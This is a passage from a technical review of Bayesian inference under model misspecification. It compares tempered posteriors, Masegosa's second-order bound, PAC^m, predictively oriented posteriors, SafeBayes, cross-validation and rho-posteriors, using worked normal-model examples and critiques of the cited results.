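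The argument for convex models shows when a mixture beats the best single member, $p_{\theta^*}$. Mixing a little of $p_\theta$ into $p_{\theta^*}$ changes the expected log-loss at the rate $1-\mathbb{E}_P[p_\theta/p_{\theta^*}]$, so some mixture does better exactly when that expectation exceeds 1 for some $\theta$. Concentrating on $\theta^*$ is therefore optimal for log-loss exactly when the expectation is at most 1 for every $\theta$, which is the central condition at $\eta=1$.

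### Two risks, two learning rates

In the model $N(\theta,1)$ with data from $N(\mu,s^2)$ and a flat prior, the expectation is $\exp\{\frac12(s^2-1)(\theta-\mu)^2\}$, so mixtures help when $s^2>1$. The posterior mixture is $N(\bar x,v)$ with $v=1+1/(\eta n)$, and its expected predictive risk is

$$\frac12\log v+\frac{s^2(1+1/n)}{2v}-\frac{s^2}2.$$

This is smallest when $v=s^2(1+1/n)$, which means $\eta=1/\{n(s^2-1)+s^2\}$. For $s^2=4$ and $n=100$ the best rate for prediction is therefore $1/304$.

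| Learning rate | Posterior standard deviation | Posterior-averaged risk | Predictive risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.040 | −0.038 |
| 1/304 | 1.74 | 1.54 | −0.802 |

The lowest possible predictive risk is −0.807, which a forecast reaches only by reproducing $P$ exactly. At $\eta=1/304$ the mixture nearly reproduces $P$, because the spread of $\theta$ adds the missing variance. But a single draw of $\theta$ at that rate predicts much worse than one at $\eta=1$, and the posterior gives almost no information about the location of $\mu$.

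### Masegosa's second-order bound

Lowering $\eta$ widens the posterior but gives it no new shape. Another approach is to minimise a bound on the mixture's own log-loss. Masegosa starts from a sharper form of Jensen's inequality. Expand $-\log y$ around the mean of $y=p_\theta(x)$ to second order. The second derivative of $-\log y$ is $1/y^2$, which is at least $1/\max_\theta p_\theta(x)^2$, so

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\log\mathbb{E}_q[p_\theta]\le-\mathbb{E}_P\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{V}(q),\qquad \mathbb{V}(q)=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\sim q}(p_\theta(X))}{2\max_\theta p_\theta(X)^2}\right].$$

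The term $\mathbb{V}(q)$ is larger when the members disagree, which lowers the bound. It requires bounded densities, so a normal model needs a lower limit on its variance. To turn the inequality into a PAC-Bayes bound, Masegosa writes the variance as an average over two independent draws from $q$ and applies the usual argument to pairs of parameters. The algorithm minimises the average log-loss on the sample, minus the sample version of $\mathbb{V}(q)$, plus $\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)/n$. The full bound also has a term that doesn't affect the choice of $q$ but depends on the unknown $P$, so the guarantee can't be computed.

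Masegosa proves that the $q$ minimising the population bound predicts at least as well as $\theta^*$, but the improvement can be zero. In the model $N(\theta,1)$, $\mathbb{V}(q)$ is at most 0.184 times the mean squared distance of $\theta$ from $\mu$, because $e^{-u^2/2}$ has slope at most $e^{-1/2}$. Spreading $\theta$ out raises the average log-loss by 0.5 times the same mean squared distance, so the minimiser puts all its mass on $\mu$, although the best mixture would predict 0.807 nats better. This contradicts the paper's remark that second-order bounds never lead to a single member. Masegosa also derives a tighter variance term, and the algorithm based on it spreads out the intercept in a regression whose assumed noise is too small.

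The experiments trained small neural networks on two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, to classify an image or to predict its lower half from its upper half. The second-order methods had lower log-loss on test data than ordinary variational inference, and the tighter version did better still. But none of the variational methods beat a single network at CIFAR-10 classification. Ensembles of a few networks did best. Masegosa started all members of an ensemble from the same weights and trained them on the same batches, so only the variance term could make them differ.

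### Averaging several draws inside the logarithm

Morningstar and colleagues avoid the variance term. Their PAC$^m$ objective draws $m$ parameters from $q$ and averages their densities before taking the logarithm:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim q}\left[\log\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^mp_{\theta_j}(X_i)\right]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)}{\eta n}.$$

When $m=1$, the minimiser is the Gibbs posterior. As $m$ grows, the first term falls towards the mixture's log-loss on the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mixture's expected log-loss is at most this objective plus $\log(1/\delta)/(\eta mn)$ plus a slack term $\psi$. The slack term depends on $P$, the prior and $m$, but not on $q$.

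The slack can grow with $m$, so a lower objective doesn't always mean a better guarantee. The slack can also be infinite. In the paper's example with two-peaked data and the model $N(\theta,1)$, the prior is normal with standard deviation 9, and the exponential moment in $\psi$ diverges at $\eta=1$ because it grows faster than the prior falls as $|\theta|$ increases. The theorem then gives no guarantee, although the method still works well. With very large $m$, the mixture comes within 0.38 bits of the truth, compared with 9.6 bits for the ordinary posterior.

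Most of that gain comes from correcting the variance, not from finding the two peaks. A single normal distribution with the true mean and variance is only about 0.25 bits from the truth. In large samples, a tempered posterior with $\eta\approx1/(16n)$ would produce almost exactly that distribution.

Three regression experiments with 10,000 observations test the method on neural networks. The entries are KL divergences from the truth to the fitted mixture.

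| What the model gets wrong | Ordinary variational inference | Masegosa's tighter method | PAC$^m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance too small | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise that varies with the input | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Outcomes with several peaks | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

The last row shows a weakness of variance corrections, as Masegosa's method widened its predictions around the mean, where few outcomes fell. When Morningstar and colleagues predicted the lower halves of images, increasing $m$ helped at first, but the improvement stopped or reversed as $m$ approached the training batch size. They suggest that either the growing slack or noisy gradients caused this.

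### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues put the mixture's loss into the objective directly. For log-loss, their posterior minimises

$$-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[p_\theta(X_i)]+\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)$$

over all distributions $q$. The Gibbs posterior has the same formula with the logarithm inside the expectation. They allow other proper scoring rules too, and their theorems take $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms.

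If some mixture beats every member of the model, the expected divergence of the new posterior's mixture from $P$ is within order $(\log n)/\sqrt n$ of the best mixture's. For large $n$, it is also strictly below that of the Gibbs posterior's mixture. If some mixture equals $P$, the expected divergence tends to zero, as in the normal example with $s^2=4$, where the limiting distribution of $\theta$ is $N(\mu,3)$. If the model is correct, the new posterior predicts at most order $(\log n)/\sqrt n$ worse than the Gibbs posterior.

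That rate is slow. At $n=10{,}000$, $(\log n)/\sqrt n$ is 0.092, while the ordinary posterior's predictive risk in a correct one-parameter normal model is 0.00005. The theorem also assumes that average losses converge to their expectations uniformly over all mixtures. Bounded scoring rules satisfy this at the stated rate, but log-loss needs further restrictions.

McLatchie and colleagues applied a 21-parameter regression to about 78,000 galaxies and quasars to predict redshift from brightness. Their posterior had lower log-loss than the ordinary posterior on held-out data, and its prediction intervals had much better coverage. The ordinary posterior's intervals were overconfident above the 90% level because the redshifts had a long upper tail.

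Another application, a logistic regression of success on distance for 5,988 golf putts, is harder to interpret. The new posterior for the effect of distance has two peaks, which McLatchie and colleagues read as a sign of two groups of golfers. But each record is a single success or failure, so the likelihood depends only on the average success probability at each distance. One group with a differently shaped curve would therefore fit as well as two groups, and the two peaks are evidence only against the logistic curve.

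Computing the posterior takes a set of interacting particles, each a candidate parameter, which move together because the loss depends on their mixture. McLatchie and colleagues say that simple versions of this method are infeasible in high dimensions and need careful tuning. One also cannot update the posterior from a new observation alone.

### SafeBayes, cross-validation and calibration

Someone who keeps the Gibbs posterior still has to choose $\eta$. The SafeBayes algorithm of Grünwald and van Ommen has four steps:

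1. Choose a grid of learning rates no larger than 1, such as $1,\frac12,\frac14,\dots$
2. For each $\eta$ and each $i$, compute the Gibbs posterior from the first $i-1$ observations.
3. Record the average log-loss of a draw from that posterior at the next observation, $-\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(X_i)]$.
4. Add up the losses over $i$, choose the $\eta$ with the smallest total, and recompute the posterior from all the data.

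Given the first $i-1$ observations, the expected loss in the third step is the posterior-averaged risk plus a constant. So for each fixed $\eta$, the total is an unbiased estimate of the sum of these risks, up to a constant.

Leave-one-out cross-validation with log-loss usually scores the mixture instead, $-\log\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(X_i)]$. Under hypercompression, the mixture scores well even though some of its members are bad, so its score does not reveal them. SafeBayes detects these members and lowers $\eta$. In ridge regression with a fixed noise variance, Grünwald and van Ommen found that SafeBayes was very similar to cross-validation with squared error, while cross-validation with log-loss did not work.

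A third aim is calibration, which means choosing $\eta$ so that, for example, 95% posterior intervals contain $\theta^*$ in 95% of samples. With one parameter, the Bernstein–von Mises formulas give $\eta=V/J$, which is $1/4$ in the normal example with $s^2=4$. In practice one has to estimate the coverage, for instance by resampling the data.

These aims conflict even in the normal example. With a flat prior, the loss that SafeBayes records at observation $i$ is, up to a constant,

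$$\tfrac12(X_i-\bar x_{i-1})^2+\frac1{2\eta(i-1)},$$

which always falls as $\eta$ rises. SafeBayes therefore chooses $\eta=1$ whatever the true variance, and intervals from that posterior are too narrow when $s^2=4$. Calibration chooses $1/4$, and log-loss cross-validation chooses roughly $1/(3n)$. SafeBayes also doesn't estimate the limit $\bar\eta$ from the central condition, which is $1/4$ here.

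### What the methods choose as the sample grows

*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) compares such methods in a small linear regression. The outcome depends on three independent standard normal covariates plus $N(0,1)$ noise, and the fitted model leaves out the first covariate, whose coefficient is 0 in the correctly specified setting and 1 in the misspecified one. The other coefficients are −0.5 and 0.1. Because the covariates are independent, leaving out the first in the misspecified setting doesn't change the best values of the other coefficients, but it raises the noise variance from 1 to 2 while the model still assumes 1. This is the same misspecification as in the normal example.

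They simulated 1,000 datasets at each of $n=100$, 1,000 and 5,000, but only 100 for SafeBayes at $n=5,000$ because it takes so much computation. The exponents below are their fitted values.

| Method | Chosen $\eta$, correct model | Chosen $\eta$, wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Approaches a constant | Approaches a constant |
| Leave-one-out, squared error | Approaches a constant | Approaches a constant |
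| 70–30 split, squared error | Infinite in about half of samples, otherwise like $n^{-0.63}$ | Infinite in about half of samples, otherwise like $n^{-0.61}$ |
| Leave-one-out, log-loss of the mixture | Infinite in about half of samples, otherwise like $n^{-0.63}$ | Like $n^{-1.04}$ |

A fifth method, which applies log-loss cross-validation to a variational approximation, behaved like the exact version.

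The normal example accounts for the last row of the table. Log-loss cross-validation sets $v$ to the average squared error of leave-one-out predictions. In a wrong model with $s^2>1$, the required extra variance tends to $s^2-1$, so $\eta$ is of order $1/n$. In a correct model, the average squared error is close to 1 and falls below 1 in about half of all samples. In those samples, widening the prediction doesn't improve the score, so the method sets $\eta=\infty$, which puts all the mass on the maximum likelihood estimate. In the other samples, the error exceeds 1 by order $1/\sqrt n$, which suggests $\eta$ of order $n^{-1/2}$, a somewhat slower decline than the fitted one.

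Squared-error cross-validation is affected only by how strongly the prior shrinks the posterior mean. With Ray and colleagues' $N(0,1)$ priors on the coefficients, the standard formula for the best ridge penalty gives $\eta$ near 0.13 in the correct model and 0.065 in the wrong one.

Ray and colleagues compared the methods on subsamples of wage data for 28,155 men from a 1988 US survey, using one fuller model and two with a term removed. Log-loss cross-validation always chose $\eta=\infty$, SafeBayes chose values close to 1, and no method chose a rate that fell like $1/n$. In the normal example, log-loss cross-validation also chooses $\eta=\infty$ when the assumed noise variance is too large, so a wrong model does not always require a lower $\eta$.

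### The thresholds $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$

Ray and colleagues let $\eta$ depend on $n$ and on the data, whereas earlier theorems on the shape of tempered posteriors assumed a fixed $\eta$. For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, they prove that the posterior approaches $N(\hat\theta,V^{-1}/(\eta n))$ when $\eta$ tends to zero more slowly than $1/n$. The posterior mean differs from the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ by order $1/(\eta n)$. The sampling error of $\hat\theta$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the posterior mean has the same normal limit as $\hat\theta$ only if $\eta$ falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

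Both thresholds are visible in the model $N(\theta,1)$ with a $N(0,1)$ prior, where the posterior is

$$N\left(\frac{\eta n}{\eta n+1}\,\bar x,\ \frac1{\eta n+1}\right).$$

Take $n=10{,}000$, $\mu=1$ and $s^2=4$, so that $\bar x$ has a standard error of 0.02. The prior pulls the posterior mean down by about 0.001 at $\eta=0.1$, 0.01 at $\eta=0.01$ and 0.09 at $\eta=0.001$. At $\eta=1/n$, the posterior mean is half of $\bar x$ and the variance is $1/2$ for every $n$. In exponential families with conjugate priors, the limiting posterior at this rate has the same form as the prior, so it need not be normal.

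The thresholds matter because log-loss cross-validation chose learning rates of order $1/n$ in the misspecified regression. A posterior with a rate this small may predict well, but the usual large-sample interpretation of its mean and intervals no longer applies.

When the method chooses $\eta=\infty$ in only some samples, Ray and colleagues describe the limit as a mixture of a normal distribution and a point mass at $\hat\theta$, but an analyst with one dataset gets one or the other. When the model is correct, log-loss cross-validation would thus leave no uncertainty about the parameter in about half of all samples.

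### Replacing KL divergence with a bounded comparison

No choice of $\eta>0$ moves the target away from the KL minimiser, which a few outliers can shift a long way. The $\rho$-posterior of Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé changes the loss instead. To compare $\theta$ with a competitor $\theta'$ at an observation, it replaces the log-likelihood ratio by

$$\frac{\sqrt r-1}{\sqrt r+1},\qquad r=\frac{p_{\theta'}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}.$$

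This quantity lies between −1 and 1, and for $r$ near 1 it is about a quarter of $\log r$. The loss of $\theta$ is the average of this quantity against the strongest competitor. In the model $N(\theta,1)$, an outlier at 100 favours $\theta=1$ over $\theta=0$ by 99.5 nats of log-likelihood, but by at most 1 on this scale.

The search over competitors made the method impractical. Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Variational Approximations for Robust Bayesian Inference via Rho-Posteriors*, replace the strongest competitor with a smooth average that favours strong ones. They fit two normal distributions with opposite objectives, one for the parameter and one for its competitors. When 10% of the 200 observations in a regression had heavy-tailed errors of size 6 or more, the ordinary posterior's risk rose to more than 2, while the $\rho$-posterior's rose only from 0.07 to 0.14. On two real datasets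 with corrupted training labels, their method did about as well as Huber regression, a standard robust method that is simpler to compute.

Their main theorem, which needs no tail condition on $P$, states that the posterior average of $H^2=h^2/2$, half the squared Hellinger distance from $P$, is at most 3 times its smallest value in the model plus a term of order $d/n$ for $d$ parameters. The factor 3 is too small. Suppose $P$ gives outcome $a$ probability 0.01 and outcome $b$ probability 0.99. One member of the model puts all its mass on $b$. Another puts 0.962 on $b$, a tiny amount on $a$ and the rest on an outcome that never occurs. Their values of $H^2$ are 0.005 and 0.024. But the comparison gives the second member $+1$ when $a$ occurs and only $-0.0097$ when $b$ occurs, an average of $+0.0004$. With enough data the posterior therefore concentrates on the second member, whose $H^2$ is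 4.8 times the smallest.

The theorem appears to swap two constants, 4 and 3/8, from the lemma behind it. With the constants corrected, the argument gives a factor of about 20. For the model $N(\theta,1)$ with true variance 4, the smallest $H^2$ is 0.106, so the bound is above 1, which is vacuous because $H^2$ never exceeds 1. The bound is still useful when the model is nearly right apart from a small share of outliers, but like other Hellinger bounds, it doesn't bound KL risk.
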